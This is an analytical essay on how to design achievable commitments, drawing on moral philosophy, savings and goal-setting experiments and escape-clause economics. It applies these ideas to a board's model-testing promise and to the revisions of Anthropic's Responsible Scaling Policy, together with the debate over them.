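Parfit showed that a theory can imply that people should not try to follow it. He calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when someone who tries to achieve his aims under the theory will, on the whole, achieve them less well. In his example, a driver's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger stops, and the driver promises a large reward for a lift home. But the driver never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once home, he would be better off not paying, so the stranger can see that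 he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. The driver would have been better off as someone who keeps costly promises.

If people misapply a theory, Parfit blames them rather than the theory. A man who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught, but is often caught, has misjudged his own interests. The driver's trouble comes from his disposition rather than from a misjudgment, and if he should pursue his own interests, as the theory holds, then he should also change that disposition if he can.

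Parfit thinks the same is probably true of *consequentialism*, the view that we should make outcomes as good as possible. If everyone constantly tried to do the most good, people would lose much of the love and absorbing work that make life happy, and they would easily persuade themselves that convenient acts were for the best. Consequentialism therefore implies that we should develop other motives. Parfit doesn't think this makes the theory fail on its own terms, because the bad effects would come from a disposition that the theory implies we shouldn't have. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes this because whatever makes us bad at choosing acts by their results may also make us bad at choosing dispositions that way. The same worry applies to comparing commitments with a formula, since a board that would deceive itself about a release date could also deceive itself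 about *p*.

The philosopher Brad Hooker applies similar thinking to moral rules. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World* quotes a version of his view in which an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value, after counting "all costs of getting the code internalized". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives an example in which a simple code, A, would be worth n once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code, B, would be worth n + 5. Getting people to accept the code costs 1 for A and 7 for B, so the less demanding code has the higher net value, n − 1 compared with n − 2.

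These costs are separate from *p*, because they arise even if everyone then follows the rule. Commitments have them too, such as the months spent persuading an investor or training staff. If getting the ideal commitment accepted costs 15 and the weaker one 5, the break-even point in the original example rises from 0.61 to 0.69.

Hooker also asks what a code would achieve if most people, say 90 percent, accepted it, rather than everyone. If we assumed that everyone accepted it, we would leave out rules about punishing offenders because we would see no use for them. For the same reason, a promise should include what its maker will do if they break it.

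Singer believes rich people ought to give to the poor until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, so most of them would have to give a great deal. In *Practical Ethics* he considers the objection that people who hear this will decide that they can't do what morality requires and so give nothing. If they would, Singer accepts that we should publicly advocate a lower standard than the true one. He suggests about 10 percent of income for people with average incomes or more, because it is more than a token but not so much that only saints could give it. He admits that any figure is arbitrary, and Berg (2024) notes that even some supporters of the 10 percent standard agree. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Call to Aid the World's Poor* describes Singer's later sliding scale, which starts at 5 percent for people earning at least $105,000.

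Whether the modest standard raises more money depends on how many people respond to each appeal and how much they give. If 200 of 1,000 people with equal incomes respond to an appeal for 10 percent of their income, together they give the equivalent of 20 full incomes. An appeal for 50 percent would need only 40 people to match that, and fewer still if some of the others, shocked by the figure, gave 15 percent to feel better. Singer says his guess that the higher standard would backfire rested on little more than discussions with students and others.

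His position also awkwardly separates what is right from what we should say is right. *Singer and the Noble Lie* suggests that the figure Singer gives publicly conceals what his theory requires. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the view that it can be right to do in secret what one shouldn't advocate openly. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this sort of view "Government House" utilitarianism because, as Parfit explains, it treats most people like the natives of a colony.

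A promiser can avoid most of this difficulty by saying openly that the commitment falls short of the ideal. A company that promises six weeks of testing would deceive people if it presented six weeks as all that anyone could reasonably ask, but not if it said that six is a minimum and twelve would be better. Singer is similarly open when he calls a tenth of one's income the least that people ought to give.

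### Does this let vice set the standard?

The formula seems open to the same complaint as actualism, that it excuses unreliability. If two equally capable companies faced the same danger, someone applying the formula could recommend twelve weeks of testing to the more conscientious one and six to the other.

Hooker has a partial reply. When he weighs the burdens of establishing a new code, he refuses to count how hard it would be for people to give up bad rules they already hold. If a society has brought people up to believe that women should be subservient to men, teaching them otherwise may be very hard, but this shouldn't count in favour of sexism. He therefore imagines teaching each code to children who haven't yet learned any. This gives the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although a non-racist code would have been much harder to establish in Mississippi.

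Under this reply, ordinary human weakness still affects the standard, but the bad habits a particular group has acquired don't. Hooker's imaginary children start out selfish, and he counts the burden of making them less so, which is one reason his code doesn't require enormous sacrifices. A company that copied his method would judge itself by what a new firm, with normal people and no history, could learn to do.

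Singer addressed the problem more directly in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had argued that a moral code must not go too far beyond ordinary people's capacities, or people will stop obeying any of it. Singer answers that this affects only what we should require of others, not what we ought to do. Most people are self-interested and won't do everything they should, but he thinks it would hardly be honest to treat that as evidence that they have no duty to do it.

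Parfit agrees, and argues that a good reason for acquiring a disposition doesn't justify what we later do because of it. In his example, a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets him make a compromising film. The man should agree, even though he knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will comply to save his career. Those later acts will still be wrong, since by then he will have only his career to protect. The same can be true of a weaker commitment. The directors may be right to promise six weeks today, but if they could easily continue for twelve when the time comes, the earlier calculation doesn't excuse stopping at six.

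Other people's failures can increase what someone ought to do. Parfit thinks that if all rich people gave the amount that would be best for them to give collectively, they might each give only a quarter or half of their income. Because most give very little, an ordinary consequentialist has to conclude that the few who are willing should each give almost everything. So a developer whose rivals don't test their models can't infer from that alone that it should test its own less.

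These replies work as long as the formula is used to choose a promise and not to decide what is right. But the two are hard to separate, because public promises influence what people expect. Singer observes that in a society where a wealthy man who gives 5 percent is considered very generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd, while elsewhere it might sound narrow-minded. If the directors promise six weeks, and rivals, investors and their own staff come to see that as normal, the directors will find it harder to promise twelve next year. This is a drawback of the weaker promise, and they should subtract it from the 60.

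## Design the weaker commitment so that it holds

If the directors promise six weeks of outside testing instead of twelve, they give up half the testing time, which may be more than they need to. A demanding promise usually has several parts, and if only one of them makes it hard to keep, the person making it can loosen that part and leave the others alone.

### Cash or vouchers

*Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) compared a stricter and a looser way of tying up schoolchildren's savings in eastern Uganda. Primary school there is officially free, but families still have to buy paper, pens and workbooks, and spent an average of 5,790 shillings a year per child on schooling. The researchers randomly assigned 136 schools to three groups. In two of the groups, 78 schools in total, pupils in the last three years of primary school could put money into a metal box at school. The other 58 schools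 served as a comparison.

The box had two padlocks. A representative elected by the parents held one key and the bank held the other, so nobody could take money out before the end of the term. When the next term began, the programme team paid out the savings and held a small market at the school, where pupils could buy supplies. In 39 schools the pupils received vouchers, which they could spend only on school goods and services at that market. In the other 39 they received cash and could spend it on anything.

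The vouchers were the stronger commitment, but pupils saved much less under them. In 2011 the average pupil in the cash schools deposited about 3,600 shillings where the programme also held a meeting for parents and about 2,900 where it didn't. In the voucher schools, the average was about 1,300 with the meeting and 1,500 without it.

The researchers had added the parents' meeting halfway through, in half the schools of each kind, because teachers reported that parents were confused about the programme. At the meeting, the team explained how the savings could help pay for a child's education. The meeting didn't raise deposits, but it seems to have changed how families used them. Pupils owned clearly more school supplies only in the cash schools with a meeting. Test scores also rose only in those schools, by 0.10 standard deviations, which is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class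 to about the 54th percentile. The meeting apparently achieved what the voucher was meant to, without discouraging families from saving.

The evidence for the test-score result is fairly weak. After Karlan and Linden corrected for the number of comparisons they made, a result this strong would be expected about one time in ten even if the programme did nothing. Pupils also reported that their savings outside school fell by more than they added at school, and the researchers can't explain why. The evidence for the gap in deposits between cash and vouchers is much stronger.

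The looser commitment was still quite strict, since both groups had to leave their money in the box until the term ended. The researchers removed only the restriction on spending, which may have worried families who expected an emergency or didn't trust the market's prices. Loosening a commitment isn't always better, since Karlan and Linden cite two American studies in which accounts with stricter limits on withdrawals attracted more savings. It helps to find out which restriction people object to before loosening any.

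### Why a floor is often the best rule

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much freedom a person should leave to a later self who will know more but also be more tempted. In their model, she will later divide a sum of money between spending and saving. She will then know how badly she needs to spend (θ), but she will also give the future only a fraction β of the weight she thinks it deserves, like John's savers in the Philippines. Nobody else can observe θ, so she can always claim that her need is great.

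A saver who locks in an exact amount beforehand can't respond to a real need, but if she leaves the choice completely open, she will save too little. Amador and colleagues show that the best rule includes a minimum level of savings, as long as her possible need has some limit. Under a fairly mild condition on how needs are distributed, the minimum is the only rule she needs, and she should be free to save any amount above it.

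The minimum should be the amount she would choose for herself at a particular level of need, θₚ, which satisfies

θₚ / β = average of θ when θ is at least θₚ

The left side accounts for temptation, which makes a need look larger. With a β of 0.8, someone whose need is 1 spends like an untempted person whose need is 1.25. The right side is the average real need in the cases where the minimum forces her to save more than she wants. The formula therefore sets the minimum at the amount that is right on average in those cases.

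Suppose her need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. Then θₚ is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the numbers from 1 to 1.5 are both 1.25. If we also assume that doubling her spending or her savings always adds the same benefit, she should save at least 44% of what she has.

| Her need (θ) | Best amount to save | Saved with no rule | Saved with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
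| 0.5 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 1.25 | 44 | 39 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 35 | 44 |

Even with the minimum, she saves slightly too little when her need is small, and the minimum makes her save slightly too much when her need is greatest. A lower minimum would help her in real emergencies, but it would also let her overspend in many lesser ones. In this example, whenever her need is above 1.2, she will want to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, so there is no reason to allow that much spending.

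The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. With a β of 0.9, the minimum is about 42 and binds her roughly a quarter of the time. With a β of 0.5, it is 50 and always binds her, which leaves her no freedom. Someone who knows she is very easily tempted should want a stricter rule than a more disciplined person would, which is nearly the opposite of promising less because one is unreliable. This result depends on the rule holding. If she could break it, she would also have to consider how strict a rule she would obey.

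A minimum alone is not always enough. *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2012) shows that the best arrangement sometimes lets people with the greatest needs withdraw more but makes them forfeit some of their money as a penalty. The forfeited money is wasted, but the penalty discourages people with smaller needs from pretending their needs are greater.

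The trade-off also depends on need being private. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify θ, the person making the commitment could write a rule for each level of need and would face no trade-off. Verification usually costs something, but Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The person may do anything within the limit, or ask for an audit and then do whatever the facts justify. In work on government budgets, Halac and Yared also note that a fiscal constitution can't list the right policy for every possible shock, so it may have to leave governments some discretion.

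### What an escape should cost

An escape clause can also work without an audit if using it carries a penalty. The economist Susanne Lohmann analysed this using the example of a central bank. Governments are tempted to create a little extra inflation to boost employment, so handing monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than they do can help. But such a banker will also do too little in a deep recession. Lohmann's solution is to let the government overrule the banker, but with a penalty for doing so.

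Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical decade has six calm years, three mild downturns and one crisis. Ministers who overrule the bank gain 2 in a calm year, 4 in a mild downturn and 20 in a crisis. The public loses 3 in a calm year and 1 in a mild downturn, because prices rise for little benefit, but gains 15 in the crisis. Ministers overrule the bank whenever their gain exceeds the penalty they personally bear for it, such as lost reputation.

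| Price of overruling the bank | When ministers do it | Result for the public over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every year | −6 |
| 3 | Mild downturns and the crisis | 12 |
| 10 | Only the crisis | 15 |
| 25 | Never | 0 |

The public does worse with an escape clause that carries no penalty than with no escape clause at all. If the penalty is too high, nobody helps in the crisis. Any penalty between 4 and 20 works equally well here, so it needn't be exact. In Lohmann's model, the central banker also knows the penalty and gives way in an extreme recession to avoid being overruled, so an escape clause can work even if the government never uses it.

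The penalty for using an escape clause has to fall on the people who decide to use it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied European governments that had fixed their exchange rates but could still devalue their currencies. He argued that harm to society as a whole can't lead policymakers to devalue only when they should, so they need a personal penalty. He suggested a salary cut, with the money going into the government's budget. Fining a company has the same problem when the shareholders pay the fine and the executives who made the decision don't.

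Obstfeld's main warning is that people's expectations can ruin an escape clause even when its penalty is well chosen. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves. Higher wages cause unemployment, which makes a devaluation more tempting. In the example, suppose the penalty for overruling the bank is 6. If people trust the government to overrule it only in a crisis, ministers would gain only 4 by doing so in a mild downturn, so they don't. But if people expect ministers to give in, and this raises the gain to 8, they do. Either expectation therefore comes true. If the higher wages also leave the public worse off by 2 a year, the result over the decade is −8, which is worse than with no escape clause.

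The damage can occur even in years when nobody uses the escape. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12 percent in 1989, compared with a European Community average of 9.6 percent, although he acknowledged that Italy's large public debt may have been another cause. In the example, a penalty of 10 for using the escape would prevent the bad outcome, because ministers would then leave the bank alone in a mild downturn whatever people expected. So it is safer to set the penalty well above the ordinary temptation than just above it.

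### Slack that people would rather not use

Individuals can give themselves an escape clause too. *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2019) tested this with 273 students and staff at an American university who tracked their steps for five weeks. After a week of normal walking, each participant received a daily step goal 20 percent above their average and one of four weekly goals, assigned at random. Some had to reach their step goal five days a week and some all seven. The others had to reach it all seven days but could use "emergency skips", either two each week or eight at any time over the four weeks.

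| Weekly goal | Days a week they reached the step goal | Chance of reaching it the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 37% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 44% |
| Seven days, two skips each week | 4.00 | 55% |
| Seven days, eight skips over four weeks | 3.82 | 48% |

Seven days with two skips requires exactly as much walking as five days, yet people with the skips reached their goal on nearly one more day a week. Nobody earned or lost any money. Part of the benefit seems to come after a bad day. Someone with a strict seven-day goal has failed for the whole week after one miss and may stop trying, much as dieters in an older experiment ate more ice cream when they believed they had already broken their diet. A person with a skip can use it and carry on. In Sharif and Shu's study, people who missed a day but didn't use a skip did no better the next day than those who had none. (Some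 of that may be because people who bother to record a skip are more committed anyway.)

Slack also helps because people try not to use it. In *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence*, Sharif (2017) paid 226 students a dollar a day to type out sets of distorted letters for a week, with a $5 bonus for meeting their goal. The bonus went to 26 percent of those whose goal was five days and 21 percent of those whose goal was seven. Among students whose goal was seven days but who could miss two if they needed to, 53 percent earned it. Another group had to do the task on five days but were told to aim for seven, and 34 percent of them earned the bonus. Setting a demanding goal with a few emergency misses apparently helped more than setting a modest goal and encouraging people to exceed it.

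Sharif also tested whether reluctance to use the slack matters. People searched for ten differences between two pictures. If they failed, some could use an "emergency" point and others a "bonus" point worth the same. The emergency group found 7.0 differences on average before giving up, and the bonus group found 6.3. The gap between the groups could be chance, but it fits the idea that slack works better when using it feels like a small loss.

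### Will people use any exit they have?

Many people distrust written exits. They expect that anyone who writes an exception into a promise will find a reason to use it, and that people will argue about whether it applies instead of keeping the promise. Some evidence supports them. Medical Xpress (2016) describes experiments in which Shin and Milkman offered people a free snack or an early finish if they did well at unscrambling sentences. Those told to think of other ways to get free food or save time did worse, largely because they wanted the reward less. Obstfeld's unlucky governments fare even worse, because having an exit harms them even when they don't use it.

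But people don't use every exit they have. In another of Sharif's experiments, people who had solved two practice word searches could either try a third, harder one or stop. Some had a goal of three and an emergency point they could use to stop, with no penalty except the feeling of having used it. Of these, 86 percent tried the third puzzle, compared with 74 percent of those who had the same goal and no emergency point. A slight reluctance to use the point was enough because they had little to gain by stopping, but it would not be enough for a board with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

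A company can usually amend its own policy, so it can abandon a commitment even if the commitment has no written exit. If it has no legitimate way out in a real emergency, its first exception will look like the end of the promise. A written exit at least lets outsiders tell an emergency from a breach. But it is safer to have no exit if the company will be most tempted to break the promise when keeping it matters most, and no outsider can check the company's excuse.

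### A better promise for the board

The directors can use these results to improve on a flat promise of six weeks. They could promise twelve weeks as a rule but allow themselves to stop any time after the end of week six, if they have a stated reason and accept a penalty. This resembles the goal of seven days with two skips, and it gives up much less than the flat promise does, but there are more ways to get it wrong.

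The *floor* is fixed at six weeks, which guarantees that much testing whatever the directors later come to believe. It also means they don't have to judge their own excuses when they are least able to judge them well. If they set the floor too high, they will break it in the first bad month, probably by treating that month as an exception. They will always keep a floor that is too low, but only because nobody ever wanted to test for less time. They should choose the longest test they would still complete if a rival had just released a better model and the investor was pressing them.

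Twelve weeks is the *public target*. It lets everyone see how far a test fell short of the ideal, and it keeps people from coming to regard six weeks as thorough. The risk is that the company will mention twelve weeks in every announcement and stop at six every time, so it should publish the actual length of each test next to the target. The target also has to be possible. While the investor's eight-week limit stands, the directors will nearly always stop early. They should get the investor to accept twelve weeks of testing, or announce a release date that already allows for it.

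The directors would use a *priced escape clause* to stop between week six and week twelve, each giving up, say, a year's bonus. The clause lets them respond to an emergency without breaking their word, and the price discourages them from declaring one too readily. If an early release would raise the value of their shares by far more than the bonus, the price is too low and they will treat it as a fee. Outsiders would then see an early stop at almost every release, each with much the same explanation. The directors shouldn't set the price by themselves, since most savers in John's study chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

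The penalty for using the legitimate exit can also be too severe. Directors unwilling to accept it may look for another way out, such as calling the release a "preview" to which the promise doesn't apply. Or they may refuse to promise anything. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, give the penalty for going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones.

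The clause also needs a trigger that someone else can observe. "If a competitor releases a comparable model" is a bad trigger because the directors would decide what counts as comparable, and a rival's release doesn't make their own model any safer. A better trigger would be that the model already in use has a dangerous flaw, the new one fixes it, and the testing laboratory agrees. This makes it much harder for the directors to claim a need when they are only impatient. It fails if the laboratory sees only the evidence that the company selects, or if the parties choose a condition that is easy to measure but turns out to have little to do with danger. A public argument over the meaning of one word is usually a sign that the trigger was too vague. Checking also takes time from the laboratory's few trained testers, so the directors shouldn't be able to ask for it every week.

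An *outside enforcer* prevents the directors from quietly excusing themselves. The Ugandan savings boxes had two padlocks for this reason. The company could put the directors' bonuses in an account that pays out only with the laboratory's signature, and give the laboratory the right to publish when each test started and ended. This arrangement depends on the laboratory's independence. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the company may approve everything, and if it does object, the company may replace it a few months later. Karlan and Linden also describe how hard it is to give a third party the right amount of discretion. The enforcer needs enough to excuse bad luck, but not so much that it can excuse any failure.

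Finally, *loosening the rule should take longer than tightening it*. The directors could let a stricter rule take effect at once, but a looser one only after a year, and never for a model already in testing. A board that wanted to release a model next month would then gain nothing by loosening the rule. The delay would also give the public and the company's own staff time to object if the next board decided to repeal the promise. Both of the Ugandan accounts had a similar delay, since pupils who wanted their money in the middle of a term had to wait.

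The delay may make directors slow to adopt a stricter rule, since they know it will take a year to undo. They could get around this by trying the rule for a fixed period and announcing the end date at the start. It is harder to stop them from avoiding the delay by describing a looser rule as a clarification. A policy that fails this way may never be formally weakened. Instead, directors will make small clarifications, most of them in the weeks before a release, and nearly all of them will reduce the required testing. The enforcer should therefore decide what counts as a clarification, and treat any change that would have allowed an earlier release as a loosening.

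## Write a safety framework that can be kept

The directors' promise covers one kind of test, but a safety framework has to cover models that nobody has built yet and dangers that nobody can measure well. The company that writes the framework usually also judges whether it has complied. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first made an ambitious if-then commitment. Anthropic added a wider escape clause a year later, and then gave up much of the original promise because it doubted that it could, or should, keep that promise on its own.

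### An implied pause and two ways out

The 2023 policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It later explained that it had expected some of the highest levels to be difficult or impossible for it to meet alone. It had hoped that by the time its models required those levels, governments would see the danger and help.

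Anthropic's promise to pause was mostly implied. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind.

Anthropic also allowed itself to loosen its commitments in some circumstances. According to GovAI, the first version of its framework let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe by reckless scaling and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

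The original exit would almost never have applied. Its replacement would apply whenever a serious rival was less careful, which is also when Anthropic would be most tempted to use it. Anthropic would decide for itself whether a rival's protections were equivalent, and lobbying is a small burden for a company that already wants regulation. GovAI concludes that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

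Anthropic loosened some smaller rules too. In October 2024, it admitted to a few lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, it narrowed ASL-3 security so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few skilled employees.

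That may be right, but Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month. If it had needed a year to loosen a rule, as the directors would under their own promise, it would have had to meet the original standard or admit that it couldn't.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The company argued mainly that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

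The table shows the main differences, largely following GovAI's comparison.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Outlined for two levels ahead | Outlined for one level ahead |
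| Models that can automate AI research | Explain how the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue the relevant Roadmap goals |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic therefore kept all its existing protections but weakened its promises about the future. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no reason.

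The new Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports partly make up for the losses. Anthropic can change the Roadmap's non-binding goals, but it says it will strive not to make them easier just because it can't achieve them. By April 2026 it had met two of these goals by launching a set of unconventional security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These were modest achievements, since launching a project is easy. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects.

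The Risk Reports are more demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and to covering some models that it uses only internally. The company must admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also lists the argument's weak points and includes a review of the argument by Claude.

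Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees. The July version, 3.4, appears to have still been in force in mid-November.

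### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and has defended it in the most detail. He isn't neutral, because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive. But he also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he is partly criticising his own work.

He originally wanted these policies to make companies treat safety work as urgent and to test practices that governments could later require. He also hoped the policies would help people agree on how dangerous AI was. A long voluntary pause was never one of his main aims, and he thinks it would usually be a mistake for one company to commit to pausing alone.

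The higher safety levels didn't make the work more urgent, because nobody could see how to reach them. People generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. RAND, a research institute, considers the strictest of its own security levels impossible at present. Anthropic's staff could work on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

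The impossible targets also made it harder for Anthropic to judge its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or a slowdown, which could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to find that the models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but the evidence was often so unclear that a slight bias could have decided the outcome. For example, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping amateurs make weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

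The break-even formula leaves out the harm a commitment can do before it applies, if it gives people a reason not to notice that they have met its condition.

Karnofsky's best evidence for setting achievable targets is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its researchers developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were getting blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly adopted the goal. He also thinks Anthropic's models wouldn't have become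 so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

The results for security were more mixed. The policy pushed Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because the files are so large. But staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others meant a standard that Anthropic probably met without the new limits. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from duller, more general improvements.

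Karnofsky concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals, as a runner does better by chasing a personal best than a world record. When Anthropic drafted its Roadmap, it asked who would have to help with each goal, whether those people thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret promising it. If Anthropic misses a goal, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and the failure will count in performance reviews. Karnofsky admits this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training, but thinks it is strong enough.

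Karnofsky's evidence doesn't fully support the change. Anthropic built its jailbreak protections under the old policy, when a sufficiently capable model was supposed to have them before release. He thinks they were built mostly because of the publicly declared goal and much less because of the threat of delay, but we can't tell from one company's experience how much each contributed.

The Roadmap has since provided a better test. Anthropic met its jailbreak-finding goal early without the threat of a pause, according to its own comparison with the bug bounties it ran from April to September 2026. This is encouraging, but it is only one goal, which Anthropic chose itself and already thought it could probably meet.

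### What the critics think Anthropic gave up

Many critics agree that Anthropic was unlikely to keep its old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting this in advance. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies to trust each other and for governments to trust them. He argues that admitting to a broken promise is the right thing to do but doesn't remove the consequences.

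Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic's staff had told people. One critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. By this account, they contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward, urged the critic to hold the company to it, and never mentioned that it applied only if other companies did the same. Another critic says people made career decisions because they believed in the promised pause.

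Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that the policy always had an escape clause and that Anthropic could always revise it. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who made which promises and who planned around them. But people who took a job years ago may find it hard to prove why, and a promise can mislead even if a footnote contains an exception. If Polly tells Pam every day that she will bring the lighter, she can't fairly blame Pam for missing a note that says "unless it's inconvenient".

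A more basic objection is that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change its policy at will. On this view, Anthropic should have described its policy as an internal plan published for transparency. Mowshowitz reads version 3 this way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could hardly revise its policy whenever it liked, since he first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work.

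A year of internal argument is an obstacle to changing the policy, and Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting the Trust. But outsiders can't see that argument, and Anthropic has promised only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public could learn of a change on the day it happens. An outsider who wanted to rely on the policy for the next six months would need Anthropic to promise six months' notice.

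Critics also use Karnofsky's point about pressure against him. If Anthropic couldn't trust itself to measure its models honestly when a pause was at stake, they argue, it shouldn't have more discretion over what to do with the results. Mowshowitz thinks that being unable to trust itself in this way would be a sign that the company's experiment in self-governance had failed. The objection is strong, but keeping the pause wouldn't have answered it, because Anthropic would still have been measuring its own models. Having someone else take the measurements would address both Karnofsky's concern and the critics'.

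Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe. He infers that anything less must be inadequate by Anthropic's own standard, and he would expect the company to try hard to meet that standard anyway, at least while it is ahead. Some critics also find it awkward for a company to urge others to follow rules that it won't promise to follow itself. Karnofsky answers that no company was going to follow such rules on its own, and that regulators are better off knowing this. Several critics noted that he has a strong financial interest in Anthropic, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

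### GovAI's three options

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was probably better than the alternatives. It describes three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

1. Keep the pause commitment and actually pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In Anthropic's view, it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.
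2. Keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came. This would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
3. Drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

GovAI prefers the third, because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that nobody will follow. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which in this report's terms means a low *p*.

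GovAI still has reservations. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking that promise by releasing one would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, whereas a report that admits the danger probably won't cause the same alarm. Other companies may cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own frameworks, without copying the Risk Reports. And if Anthropic believes that only collective action can solve the problem, GovAI thinks it should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

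GovAI also thinks that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. These promises would have been a small burden, and they have most of the features that seem to make promises reliable, because they are narrow and don't depend on what rivals do.

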